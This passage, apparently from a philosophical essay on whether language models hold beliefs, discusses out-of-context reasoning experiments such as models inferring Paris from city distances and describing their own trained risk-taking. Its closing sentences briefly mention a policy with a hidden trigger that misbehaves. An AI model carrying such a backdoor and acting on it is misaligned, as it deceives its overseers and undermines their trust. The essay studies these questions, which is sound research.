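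Hofweber and colleagues call a person with contradictory beliefs *irrational*, because the person falls short of a standard that applies to them, and a toaster *arational*, because no such standard applies to it. Incoherent answers alone don't show which term fits a language model. Missing a six-hop conclusion is no reason to call a model arational, since people often miss such conclusions. If a model accepted that blackbirds are birds and that all birds have wings, but kept denying that blackbirds have wings, we would have more reason to doubt that it believed the first two claims.

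### Conclusions from scattered evidence

The models discussed so far draw fewer conclusions than closure would require, but in other experiments models draw conclusions that look much harder. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained models on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, identified only by a number. No training document named the city, yet a model could afterwards say that it was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any reasoning.

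Experiments with other kinds of evidence gave similar results. Models that had seen only the results of individual coin tosses could report whether the coin was biased. Models that had seen only a function's inputs and outputs could sometimes state the function. These abilities were unreliable, especially in smaller models and with complicated patterns.

A model can find Paris from a set of distances but can't find the birthplace of Russ's spouse from two sentences, plausibly because it identifies Paris during training. Distances to three suitably placed cities are enough to fix a position on the map, and a model can reduce its errors on all the distances at once by treating the numbered city as Paris. When someone later asks about the city, the model only has to use what it has already learned. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, the model can predict each fact perfectly without connecting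 Russ to Showing, so training on those facts doesn't push it to make the connection.

If this is right, we can ascribe the belief about Paris to the trained model as an ordinary stored belief, which it reached through training rather than by inference when it answered. We can't assume that it will combine this belief with others.

Models can sometimes draw conclusions about themselves in this way. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky economic choices, using examples that never called the choices risky. The models could then describe themselves as inclined to take risks. Shah's policy with a hidden trigger needn't know that it will misbehave, but an interpreter should ask a language model before assuming that it doesn't know either.
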